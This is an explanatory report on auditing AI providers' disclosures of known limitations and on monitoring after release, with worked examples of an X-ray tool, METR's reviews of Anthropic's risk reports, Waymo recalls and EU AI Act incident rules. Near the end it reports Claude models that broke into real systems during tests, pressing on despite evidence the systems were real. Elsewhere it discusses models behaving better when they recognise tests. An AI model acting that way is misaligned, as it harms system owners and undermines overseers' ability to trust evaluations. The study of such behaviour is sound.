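Some of the information that seems to be missing is public but hard to find. For six companies that didn't submit a report, Wan and colleagues searched the public record and had an AI agent search it too. On average, for 13 of the 100 indicators, the agent found information that the researchers had overlooked, and for eight, the researchers found information that the agent had missed. Studies that rely on one search, or on software that reads only certain sources, will therefore tend to overstate how much is undisclosed, though a hospital manager with only an afternoon to search would miss the same information.

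Companies have other information that they have not written down for outsiders. This is the best explanation for the missing test settings. Running a language model requires a temperature and a length limit, even if both are defaults, so testers could have recorded them. When the transparency index team asked companies to complete a standard report in 2024, the companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. They are unlikely to have considered this information secret if they published it on request. Software that saves the settings with each score would close most of this gap with little effort.

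Sometimes the provider doesn't have the information, as with vendors that build on another company's model. Some vendors suggested adding standard answers to the FactSheet for widely used models. The index gives a company credit if it names the supplier that holds the missing information, which at least tells readers whom to ask. But not knowing about a component is a poor reason to leave out performance results. A vendor can test its own chatbot on a city's questions without knowing how the supplier trained the underlying model.

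Deliberate withholding is easiest to establish when a company stops publishing something, as AI21 Labs did with its energy use, or when it gives a reason for withholding it. AI developers restrict access to raw reasoning because competitors could train models on it and because it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. Copyright lawsuits also give them a reason to say little about training data. None of these reasons applies to listing missed pneumothorax as a known limitation.

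For failure modes of that kind, outsiders usually can't tell whether the provider never tested for the problem or found it and didn't disclose it. A company that expects bad news to hurt sales has less reason to test for problems and more reason to withhold any it finds. A law that covered only known limitations would make this worse by rewarding providers for not testing, since they would then have nothing to disclose. The AI Act partly avoids this by requiring tests and by covering foreseeable problems as well as known ones.

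Buyers can seek better disclosure without waiting for the law to require it. A city or hospital can list the conditions it cares about instead of asking an open question about limitations. For each condition, it can ask the provider to give a result or choose one of three answers: not tested, tested but confidential, or known only to a supplier. An honest provider loses little by answering. If a provider answers "not tested" when it has a bad result on file, the buyer can later hold that false statement against it.

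## How auditors use the disclosures

A hospital may read in the instructions for use that an X-ray tool misses a quarter of untreated collapsed lungs, but it has only the provider's word for that figure. An auditor can compare the figure with the provider's records, rerun some of the tests and look for problems the provider left out. What the audit establishes depends largely on how much the provider lets the auditor see.

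### From an entry to checkable claims

The auditor begins by breaking each entry into statements that evidence could show to be false. The invented X-ray entry contains at least five:

| Claim in the entry | Where the auditor looks | What would contradict the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Version 2.3 missed 50 of 200 collapsed lungs without a drain, at a threshold of 0.60 | Test log with a score for each image | A different count, version or threshold |
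| The test covered every confirmed case at three hospitals in 2025 | The hospitals' own lists of diagnoses | Confirmed cases missing from the test |
| The developers had used none of the images | Training data | The same patient in both sets |
| Retraining did not lower the miss rate | Results of the retrained versions | No such results, or a lower rate |
| The tool never removes an image from the reading queue | The software as a hospital has installed it | An image that disappears |

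The claim about retraining matters because the provider uses it to justify issuing a warning instead of fixing the tool. The claim about the queue could be true but still falsely reassuring. A triage tool moves suspicious images to the front, so an image without an alert stays in the queue but waits behind every false alarm. The auditor should therefore measure waiting times too.

### Following a figure back to the images

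The auditor traces the figure of 50 missed cases in test report 14 to the test log, then to the list of images, then to the hospitals' records, because the signature on the report doesn't make the figure correct. To check whether someone has edited the log, the auditor can use a *hash*, a short code that a computer calculates from a file and that changes if the file changes. If the provider recorded the log's hash on 12 March, the auditor can confirm that nobody has edited the log since, but not that nobody edited it before then.

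Financial auditors compare the accounts against the invoices to catch invented entries, and the invoices against the accounts to catch missing ones. The second check matters more for disclosures of known limitations, because a provider has more reason to leave out bad results than to invent them.

In the X-ray example, the provider states in its entry that the test covered every confirmed case at three hospitals and that the tool has not been tested on patients lying down. These statements are unlikely to both be true, because hospitals X-ray many patients lying down. Suppose the hospitals' lists contain 1,040 cases, and the provider removed 40 images of patients lying down, none of whom had a drain. If the tool misses 18 of those 40, its miss rate for patients without drains rises from 25% (50 of 200) to 28% (68 of 240). The report would still match the log, because the provider removed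 the images before running the test.

### Repeating tests and adding new ones

Rerunning an X-ray tool on 1,000 stored images takes little work, so the auditor can repeat the whole test and compare the scores one by one. Human judgements take more work to check, so the auditor checks only a sample. For example, a second radiologist could review 60 of the 200 images labelled "no drain". If all 60 labels are right, the share of wrong labels among the 200 is probably below 5%, by the same 3/n rule used for tests without failures. Wrong labels can make the tool look better than it is. If 20 of the 200 patients actually had a drain and the tool missed none of those 20 cases, the true miss rate for patients without a drain would be 50 of 180, or 28%, rather than 50 of 200, or 25%.

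A rerun on the provider's own images can't show whether the result holds elsewhere. Suppose the auditor collects 200 new images of untreated patients from a fourth hospital, and the tool misses 64 of them, or 32%. That is 7 percentage points above the disclosed 25%, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −2 to 16 points, so chance could explain it. The auditor should decide in advance how large a difference would contradict the claim. Otherwise, the auditor's attitude toward the provider could determine how the result is interpreted.

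The auditor also adds critical scenarios the provider did not choose, and the "not tested" line is a good place to start. When a patient lies on their back, air in the chest tends to collect at the front, where it is harder to see on an X-ray. The auditor could run the tool on the 40 images the provider removed and 20 more from the fourth hospital. In this example, the tool misses 27 of the 60, or 45%.

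### Looking for omissions

To find limitations that the provider left out, the auditor compares the entry with complaints, incident reports, notes on earlier versions and the documentation for similar products. The X-ray entry covers only missed cases, so an auditor who knows that similar tools also raise false alarms would ask for results on false alarms.

The overlap between two searches also gives a rough idea of how much is missing. If the provider lists a limitations, the auditor independently finds b, and c of these appear on both lists, the estimated total is

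N ≈ a × b / c.

If the provider lists 40 limitations, the auditor lists 10, and 8 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 40 × 10 / 8 = 50. The provider's list would then be missing about ten limitations, two of which the auditor has found. The formula assumes that every limitation is equally easy to find, but both parties tend to find the obvious ones, so the true total is probably higher.

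Preparing for an outside review can reveal an omission. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company had used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, a US nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, Anthropic noticed that the search had missed a set of tests with internet access, including a fourth incident from January. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other case as serious.

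Anthropic's first disclosure gave the size of the search, but readers could not tell from that number that some relevant transcripts were missing. An auditor should therefore ask how a provider decided what to search, as well as what it found.

### A finding that needs an answer

When the evidence contradicts a claim, the auditor writes a finding. It should contain enough detail for the provider to dispute it, and it should set a deadline. For the X-ray tool, it could read:

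> Finding 3 concerns patients lying down. The provider recommends the tool for emergency departments, where staff often X-ray patients in this position. On 60 such images of untreated collapsed lungs, version 2.3 missed 27 (45%; 95% interval 33% to 58%). The provider had removed 40 of these images from its own test, although test report 14 describes the test as covering every confirmed case. Clinicians who rely on the published miss rate of one in four will expect too much of the tool in these patients. Within 30 days, the provider should correct the report, add the 45% miss rate to the instructions for use and notify existing customers, or send evidence that the result is wrong.

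The provider can correct the problem, dispute the result, or accept the risk and explain why. If the provider says only that it "takes the finding seriously", it has done none of these, and the auditor should keep the finding open. If the provider changes the tool, the auditor tests the new version before closing the finding.

An auditor can find a provider's evidence poor and still agree with its conclusion. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a report in which Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic's evidence included a survey of how people used the model internally. METR found that the survey summary had counted one missing answer as a negative one, and that the survey was too small and its answer options too coarse to reveal much about the risk. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion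 based on the report's evidence alone, but it agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

Anthropic then planned changes to the report, and METR updated its review to account for them. METR's updated *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* still finds that the report does not adequately support its conclusion, because correcting the count did not fix the weak survey.

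### How claims fit into an assurance case

An assurance case connects separate claims to the decision that depends on them. It starts with a main claim, divides it into smaller ones, and gives evidence for each. For the X-ray tool, the main claim could be that version 2.3 is safe enough for emergency departments as an addition to normal reading. The provider might support it with four smaller claims:

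1. The provider knows how often the tool misses a collapsed lung in emergency patients. (Evidence: test report 14.)
2. Patients whose images get no alert do not wait dangerously longer than before. (Evidence: waiting times at one hospital.)
3. Clinicians have urgent images read without waiting for an alert. (Evidence: none, since the entry lists this as untested.)
4. The provider will notice if the miss rate rises. (Evidence: its monitoring plan.)

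The finding about patients lying down weakens the first claim. The third claim has no evidence, so the main claim would lack support even if test report 14 were flawless. An auditor who checked only the test figures could easily miss this because the figures contain no errors.

Confidence also falls as claims accumulate. If an auditor is 90% confident in each of four claims and the main claim needs all of them, the auditor's confidence that all four hold can be anywhere from 60% to 90%. If the claims are independent, it is 0.9⁴, or about 66%.

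Whoever writes an assurance case tends to look for evidence that supports it. Auditors counter this by listing *defeaters*, reasons why a claim might be false, and checking whether the provider has answered each one. One defeater for the second claim is that the hospital measured waiting times in a quiet month. The provider can answer it with data from a busy month or narrow the main claim. Limiting the tool to patients who can sit or stand would answer the finding about patients lying down, but it would make the tool much less useful to an emergency department.

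### Who audits under the AI Act

The AI Act has two main procedures for assessing conformity. Under *internal control*, the provider checks its own quality management system, technical documentation and development process, and declares that the system complies. Most of the Act's listed uses follow this procedure, including the city's aid system. Nobody outside the company has to examine the documentation before release, so internal control is not an independent audit.

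The X-ray tool would generally need to be assessed by a *notified body*, an organisation that a national authority has approved to assess products, because EU medical device law already requires this for most diagnostic software. Under the Act, notified bodies can examine the training and test data, demand further evidence, and run their own tests if the provider's tests don't satisfy them. As a last resort, they can demand access to the trained model. A notified body could therefore carry out every step of the X-ray audit described above.

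The notified body may not ask for more tests, though. The manufacturer chooses and pays it, and the standards that would specify adequate tests are still missing. A notified body that asks for 60 extra images of patients lying down has to justify the cost to a manufacturer that could take its next product to another notified body.

### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 requires outside audits but sets hardly any standard for them. The city has enforced it since July 2023. An employer may use an automated tool for hiring or promotion only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary. The main figure is the impact ratio:

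impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group.

If a tool selects 20% of men and 14% of women, the ratio for women is 0.14 / 0.20 = 0.70. Federal guidelines have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.70 and keep using the tool. The auditor must compare applicants by sex and by race or ethnicity, but doesn't have to compare them by age or disability or check whether the tool picks suitable people. The auditor may also combine data from several employers, so the overall ratio can be above 0.8 even when one employer's ratio is below it.

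The law does not require most of the steps in the X-ray audit. An auditor can comply by calculating ratios from data that the employer or vendor supplies, without tracing the data to its source or checking whether any applicants are missing from it. The law also does not require anyone to respond to the findings.

Enforcement has been weak too. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports. They couldn't tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because it covers only tools that largely replace or outweigh human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement. The state auditors found at least 17 possible violations among 32 companies that city officials had already reviewed, where the officials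 had found one problem.

### Voluntary audits of frontier developers

No law yet gives outside auditors of the most capable general-purpose models the powers of a notified body. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system of private auditors who would get deep access to confidential information and publish conclusions that outsiders can rely on. The auditors would check a company's own claims and assess its practices against its policies, the law and good industry practice.

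Auditors would examine the whole company, because studying one part in isolation can lead to the wrong conclusion. Their review would include models that only the company's own staff use, its computer security, and how its managers decide whether a model is safe to release.

Audits differ greatly in how much they establish, so Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels. They describe the first as the best of current practice and recommend it as the minimum for frontier AI. At this level, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can mainly judge a particular system. At the second level, which Brundage and colleagues want the leading developers to reach soon, auditors see more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and examine its risks more broadly. At the fourth level, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything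 important. The third and fourth levels are not yet feasible, so even in a very good audit today, auditors have to assume some honesty from the company.

Like a STREAM score, a level doesn't measure how safe the system is. After a thorough audit, auditors could be highly confident that a model is dangerous.

Several of the proposal's authors work for organisations that carry out such assessments, including METR and Apollo Research, and would benefit from more demand for them. To address this conflict of interest, the proposal recommends disclosure of auditors' financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies, and a body to oversee auditors, modelled on the one that supervises accounting firms in the United States.

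Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of verification is premature, because AI companies' claims about losing control of their models are too imprecise to verify or disprove. Cotra, who works on METR's investigations but writes in a personal capacity, concludes that outside investigators should behave more like scientists, coming up with their own hypotheses about the risk and publishing as much of the evidence as possible. This criticism applies well to the kind of claim METR had to assess in October, but much less to a precise claim such as "50 of 200 missed".

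### METR's review of Anthropic's Risk Report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) resembles an assurance case. One section covers *misalignment*, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic supports its overall assessment of that risk with eight numbered claims, some divided into subclaims. It claims, for example, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe undetected misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards are likely to prevent a catastrophe in most of the situations considered. Anthropic also lists limitations, such as that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

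*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gives METR's assessment of that section. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained material missing from the public one, and they call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review, but it redacted nothing. METR made minor changes after Anthropic's feedback but kept all its conclusions.

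METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of a catastrophe low as of July 2026. But METR based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and gave much less weight to the safeguards and alignment training. It described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

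The reason a model is judged safe determines how long that conclusion will last. If the model is safe because it can't do much harm, every more capable successor needs a new argument, but if it is safe because monitoring would catch any harmful behaviour, the conclusion might carry over to the next model. A reader who saw only that both organisations considered the risk low would miss this difference.

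Some of the examples in the internal report led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Suppose, hypothetically, that there is a 2% chance that a model has a severe misalignment nobody has noticed, and a 40% chance that the safeguards would fail to stop it. The combined risk is 0.8%. If the withheld examples raise the chance of failure to 80%, the combined risk doubles to 1.6%, but people who have seen only the public evidence would still estimate it at 0.8%.

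Anthropic may have had good security reasons to withhold the examples, but the redactions made the public version look better than the full one. The review corrected that impression without revealing the examples. This is a strong argument for letting an auditor see unredacted material and publish a general conclusion.

### More access, more redactions

In October, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, as it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic argues that evaluators should see the sensitive information it can't publish, and publish their conclusions instead.

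METR's later *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research, shows a drawback of this approach. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. METR had the right to disclose that these redactions existed and mattered, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know how much they have to take on trust, but they can't check METR's reasoning.

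The two organisations also differed on whether Anthropic's models had crossed its early warning threshold. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the models of July 2026 posed a low catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to the consultant Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic told the public in August that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. In the private version, it put its central estimate just below a doubling and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. The public statement was consistent with the central estimate but omitted how close that estimate was to a doubling.

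Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not, because it lacks independence, has too few staff, and has only the authority Anthropic chooses to give it. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

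METR repeatedly criticizes Anthropic's evidence in its reviews, which would be hard to explain if it were simply protecting the company. The objection that METR lacks authority is much harder to answer, because METR can publish a finding but can't make Anthropic respond or delay a release, and Anthropic could end the arrangement. Readers also can't know whether a company with a veto has ever used it to suppress a review, unless the contract requires disclosure.

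### What different kinds of access can establish

| Access | What an auditor can establish | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | What the provider recorded, when, and whether its records agree with each other | Whether the records are true and complete |
| Queries to the system | How the version behind the interface responds to the auditor's inputs | Rare failures, and whether customers get the same version |
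| Data with code | Whether the published figures follow from the data, and whether test cases leaked into training | Whether the data represents real users, and whether the provider handed over everything |

Auditors can use documents to catch contradictions, such as an entry that is described as covering "every confirmed case" but includes no patients lying down. They can use queries to find limitations that no document mentions. But according to *Adversarial Multiplicity* (2026), even with both documents and queries, auditors cannot rule out that a provider chose its model selectively.

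An auditor with the data and code can recalculate the results and look for excluded cases. The auditor of the X-ray tool, for example, would use them to confirm that no patient appears in both the training and test sets. But the auditor still needs an outside source, such as a hospital's list of diagnoses, to find what the provider never collected.

Staff can explain gaps in the records. An engineer can tell an auditor in a minute why 40 images are missing, for example, but the auditor then has to check the explanation. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied internal materials, answered written questions and made staff available for interviews.

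General-purpose models may also behave better when they recognise a test. In March 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Its main disagreement was that the model's awareness of being tested might weaken the evidence that it was well aligned (METR, 2026). More test queries don't help if the model recognises all of them. Records of the model's behaviour in real use can help, so auditors have another reason to ask for more than an interface for querying the model.

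### When the audit itself is wrong

Auditors write software too, and a fault in it can produce a convincing but false result. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, documented the faults in their own audit of five safety benchmarks, which they ran on two small language models. They made controlled changes to the questions. Changes of format or wording should leave the score about the same, whereas some changes of meaning should alter it. They found five types of failure:

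- *Changes that never reached the model.* One type of edit altered a field that the scoring software didn't read. On two benchmarks, every one of these edits left the scored question exactly as it was. A check on another part of the software had put the figure at 0.2% and 1.8%.
- *Answers that the software couldn't read.* On one benchmark, the software recognised only 44% of a model's answers and counted the rest as wrong.
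- *Scoring that didn't follow the benchmark's rules.* In one case, the software looked only at the model's most probable next words, and the words it needed were often not among them.
- *Uncertainty calculated for the wrong comparison.* Resampling the original and altered questions separately, instead of in pairs, makes the uncertainty look larger than it is.
- *One measure for benchmarks with opposite goals.* A change of meaning should reverse the answer on a test of truthfulness. On a test of social bias, swapping the group in the question should change nothing, so a fair model gets a low score.

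A small fault can have a large effect on the result. The audit's main measure was

ratio = effect of changing the meaning / effect of changing the surface,

where the surface effect is the larger of the format and wording effects, and the software never divides by less than 0.01. Suppose a change of meaning moves the score by 0.10 and a change of format moves it by 0.08. The ratio is 1.25. If a bug reduces the measured surface effect to zero, the ratio becomes 0.10 / 0.01 = 10, and the benchmark appears to be excellent. The scoring bug in the third failure had this kind of effect, and the researchers had introduced it themselves while repairing another fault.

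An X-ray audit could go wrong in the same way. If the auditor blurs the images to test the tool's robustness, but the tool loads the original files from memory, the scores won't change and the auditor will report that blur makes no difference. The auditor could catch this by heavily blurring a few images and checking that their scores change.

Li and colleagues propose six checks before anyone treats such an audit as confirmed. None of their ten combinations of model and benchmark could have passed all six, because they had not yet fully implemented two of the checks. The study covers one audit with 200 questions per benchmark, so it shows that these faults occur but not how often. Auditors, like providers, should therefore publish enough intermediate results for someone else to notice a fault.

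### Safeguards and their costs

An auditor can register a test plan in advance, with a date that a third party can confirm. The plan states which cases the auditor will test, how the auditor will score them, and what result would contradict the claim, so that neither side can change the threshold later. Li and colleagues registered a plan in April 2026 that included a human check of their measure and a fallback in case they dropped the check. They did drop it, so under the fallback they had to rename the measure and withdraw the claims that depended on the check. Without the plan, readers might never have known that a check was missing.

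Registration can discourage an auditor from following up a surprise, such as the 40 missing images. The sensible approach is to allow extra tests, label them as unplanned, and confirm important results on new cases.

An auditor who can install the software can easily keep to a fixed version, because a hash identifies it exactly. If a model runs on the provider's servers, the provider could change it during the audit without notice. The contract should therefore require the provider to keep the audited version available and record any changes, including changes to standing instructions and filters. Brundage and colleagues want each conclusion to state its assumptions, so that the conclusion expires when those assumptions no longer hold. The provider then needs a repeat audit of the parts that changed.

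Fuller access probably improves audits more than any other safeguard, but it can make auditors more dependent on the company. An evaluator who works alongside the company's staff learns more from them but may also become more reluctant to embarrass them. Publishing the evidence helps, as Cotra argues, because outsiders can then judge whether the evaluator was competent and tough enough. When a company won't allow this, an easy second best is to state whether the redacted information was important to the report's conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. Readers of the November assessment learned that some redacted information was important to its conclusions. Every audit report could include such a statement.

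Providers will also tell auditors more if being open doesn't leave them worse off than staying silent. In the United States, pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to a confidential system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty, though not for accidents or crimes. A similar rule for AI could reduce the penalty when a provider warns its customers about a limitation and reports it before anyone else finds it, and keep the full penalty when a provider knew about a limitation and hid it. The rule should not remove a patient's right to compensation, or a provider could escape responsibility for harm just by reporting the problem.

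Auditors and outside researchers also need protection, since a company could threaten to sue them or close their accounts over an unwelcome test. Brundage and colleagues recommend legal safe harbours for work done in good faith, provided the auditor follows established practice. For the X-ray tool, a clause in the hospital's purchase contract could provide part of this protection by allowing the hospital to test the tool on its own images and publish the miss rate.

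## Keeping the disclosure current after release

An audit covers one version of a system during one period. Afterwards the provider updates the software, hospitals buy new scanners, and users run into failures that no tester thought of. A list of known limitations stays accurate only if the provider keeps correcting it for as long as people use the system.

### From a failure to a new entry

Suppose a hospital tells the provider of the X-ray tool about a missed collapsed lung. The provider first compares the case with its published entry. If the patient had no chest drain, the failure is *known*, because the provider has already disclosed that the tool misses one such case in four. If the tool turns out to miss more than one in four, the limitation is *worse than stated*. If the image came from a new portable scanner that no entry covers, the failure may be *new*.

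It takes many cases to show that a limitation is worse than stated. Suppose the hospital had 20 collapsed lungs in patients without drains, and the tool missed nine instead of the expected five. If the true miss rate is 25%, the chance of a result at least this bad is about 4%, so a provider with 50 such customers should expect about two of them to report one even when the entry is right.

The provider should therefore pool results from all its customers, including those that never complained. If the tool missed 350 of 1,000 cases across the 50 hospitals, the miss rate is 35%, and the 95% interval for the difference from the original test is about 3 to 17 percentage points. That is enough evidence to correct the entry. Hospitals can supply these figures fairly easily because radiologists eventually read every image in the queue, though the figures will still omit cases that both the tool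 and the radiologist missed.

The provider should test a new failure before adding it to the disclosure. For example, if an imaging tool fails on images from a portable scanner, the provider collects more such images, checks whether the tool fails on those too, and adds some of them to a permanent test set that it runs on every later version. It then repairs the tool, excludes portable scanners from the operating conditions, or publishes the limitation. A repair can take months to reach every hospital, so the provider usually needs to warn deployers in the meantime. It should contact them directly, since few people reread instructions for use.

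At the next audit, the auditor can sample failure reports and follow each one to its classification, its test and the notice to customers. Reports that the provider classed as "known" deserve particular attention, because that label creates the least work for the provider.

### Waymo's gates and chains

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has left an unusually detailed public record of this process. In May 2024 the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation into 22 incidents, 17 of them collisions. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024), Waymo had reported the collisions under a standing federal order. Mandatory crash reports alone would have missed the other incidents, such as cars driving in opposing lanes, which the regulator found in public sources.

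On 12 May 2025, Waymo filed a recall of the software in 1,212 vehicles because some of its cars had hit gates or chains hanging across the road. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), Waymo's filing with the regulator, NHTSA, gives the chronology. NHTSA had asked about seven collisions that occurred between December 2022 and April 2024, and Waymo later told it about nine more. Nobody was hurt in any of them. Waymo's safety processes had identified these barriers as a weakness before the investigation began, and software updates were already in progress. The main update came out on 7 November 2024 and reached the whole fleet by 26 December.

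The recall therefore came more than four months after the repair and made no further repairs. The delay matters less for Waymo than it would for most providers, because Waymo owns all the cars and can update them itself. A hospital that relied on a provider to announce the fault would have kept using the faulty version without a warning.

The filing also gives little evidence that the repair worked. Waymo wrote that the update "significantly reduced the likelihood" of such collisions, but gave no rate before or after it. It attributed the collisions to how the software detected or responded to the barrier, and left the field for the cause blank. The last of the nine additional collisions happened on 11 December, when some cars already had the new software and others may not have, so an auditor would want to know which version that car was running. The Star's *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving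 collisions, unexpected behavior* (2025) reports that NHTSA closed the investigation in July 2025, citing Waymo's recalls and the agency's own analysis of the data.

Waymo has also dealt with a failure by narrowing the conditions in which its cars operate. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car detected floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and drove in anyway. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that, on the same day, Waymo restricted driving at times and places with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. Waymo was still developing a final remedy when it filed the recall in May.

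Describing a failure too narrowly can make the repair too narrow as well. In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned freeway construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars recognise and respond to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered lanes under construction by driving between the cones, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Tests that covered only closed ramps would not have caught this. NHTSA had listed cars entering construction zones as one reason for its 2024 investigation, although the cause may have been different then.

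### When an old test result stops counting

Updates can also create failures. In August 2025 Waymo released software that changed how its cars predicted what other road users would do. The new predictions affected an existing feature that moves cars out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. The software sometimes classed a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on while the red lights were still flashing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) dates the first known case to 22 September, within weeks of the broad rollout. Waymo found the problem through its own monitoring and began installing a correction on 5 November. The cars received 12 traffic citations for this behaviour but hit nobody.

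The feature that failed was already in Waymo's system before that release. The fault lay in how the old and new parts worked together, so a provider that retested only the parts it had changed could easily have missed it.

Other changes affect old results differently, as the X-ray tool shows.

| Change | Example | What the provider can still use |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Version 2.4, retrained on more untreated patients | The test images, but none of the scores |
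| New users | A tool from a treatment ward moves to an emergency department | The subgroup rates, with new weights, if the patients within each subgroup are similar |
| New data | A hospital replaces its scanners | Scores for the old scanners only |
| Removed safeguard | A hospital lets the tool take images out of the reading queue | The miss rate, but not the residual risk, because nobody may ever read a missed image |

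The last case is the easiest to overlook, because every test figure in the entry remains correct. If a provider builds on another company's model, the supplier may also update that model without telling the provider. The provider can avoid this by buying access to a fixed version, or at least check for changes by rerunning a small set of tests every day.

### Monitoring and incident reports

Under Article 72 of the AI Act, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX*, providers of high-risk systems must collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life to check whether the system still meets the Act's requirements. Those requirements cover the accuracy figures in the instructions for use, so the X-ray provider would have to notice that its figure had risen from 25% to 35%. The provider's monitoring plan is part of the technical documentation.

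The original Act required the Commission to prescribe a template for the plan by February 2026. The European Union has since replaced this requirement with guidance and a voluntary template, partly to let providers fit the plan to their own organisation. The Commission's new deadline is 2 September 2027, three months before the first providers have to comply.

Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) quotes the Act's definition of a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly" leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The provider must report as soon as it has established that the system caused, or probably caused, the incident. The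 table gives the reporting deadlines, taken from the European Commission's *Article 73* and CounselStack's copy of California's SB 53.

| Event | Law | Latest date for the report |
|---|---|---|
| Serious incident | AI Act | 15 days after the provider or deployer learns of it |
| Death | AI Act | 10 days |
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or an infringement affecting people in several EU countries | AI Act | 2 days |
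| Critical safety incident | SB 53 | 15 days after discovery |
| Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | SB 53 | 24 hours |

A provider in the EU can send an incomplete first report and finish it later. It must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. Until it has told the authorities, its investigation must not alter the system in a way that could obscure the cause. A provider that wants to install an urgent correction should therefore keep an exact copy of the version that failed. If a deployer can't reach the provider, the reporting duty passes to the deployer. *EU AI Act unpacked 30*, by the law firm Freshfields, treats a provider as unreachable after 24 hours without an answer.

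Under this Article 73 procedure, medical device manufacturers report only breaches of fundamental-rights law, so a death after a device missed a collapsed lung would fall under medical device law instead. The procedure would cover the city's aid system more fully. If the system unlawfully refused elderly applicants because it misread their handwriting, the provider would have 15 days to report it.

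Articles 72 and 73 have hardly anything to apply to for now, because the Omnibus postponed the rules on which systems count as high-risk. Those rules are in Chapter III, and the Omnibus formally postponed only parts of that chapter, not the two articles, which are in Chapter IX. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, gives the same dates for incident reporting as for the other high-risk duties in its *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*: 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Providers of older systems with unchanged designs may be exempt from both articles for longer.

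SB 53 already requires incident reports, but only from developers of frontier models and only for a short list of events. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* lists serious harm caused by tampering with a model, a catastrophic risk that materialises, loss of control that leads to injury or major property damage, and a model deliberately evading its developer's safeguards. Developers need to give only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use. They don't have to say whether they already knew of the weakness or had disclosed it. The reports are exempt from public-records requests, but the public will get an anonymised annual summary starting in 2027.

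Developers also have to publish a new transparency report before they modify a frontier model, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*. Customers may therefore learn more about a weakness from the next model's report than from the incident that revealed it.

### Anthropic's account of its own incidents

Anthropic's September 2026 assessment of the four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems includes far more than the few facts California requires. The models' instructions described their environment as a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet.

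Anthropic examined the models' behaviour and judged it misaligned, although it could reasonably have just recorded a testing mistake and closed the connection. The models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in these four cases.

The finding about the agent's behaviour belongs in a list of known limitations because a business that lets an agent work on its network needs to know that the agent may carry on after signs that it has left the permitted area. Customers will never encounter Anthropic's faulty test setup, so the list does not need to include it. The account also suggests a critical scenario for other developers to test, in which an agent meets growing evidence that its supposed simulation is real.

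Four incidents show that this can happen, but a customer can't infer from them how often it does. Anthropic was also investigating its own models, and its first search missed one of the four. Still, an intrusion that injures nobody and does little damage may well fall outside California's definitions, so the public might have learned nothing about these incidents without a voluntary account.

### Loosening oversight in stages

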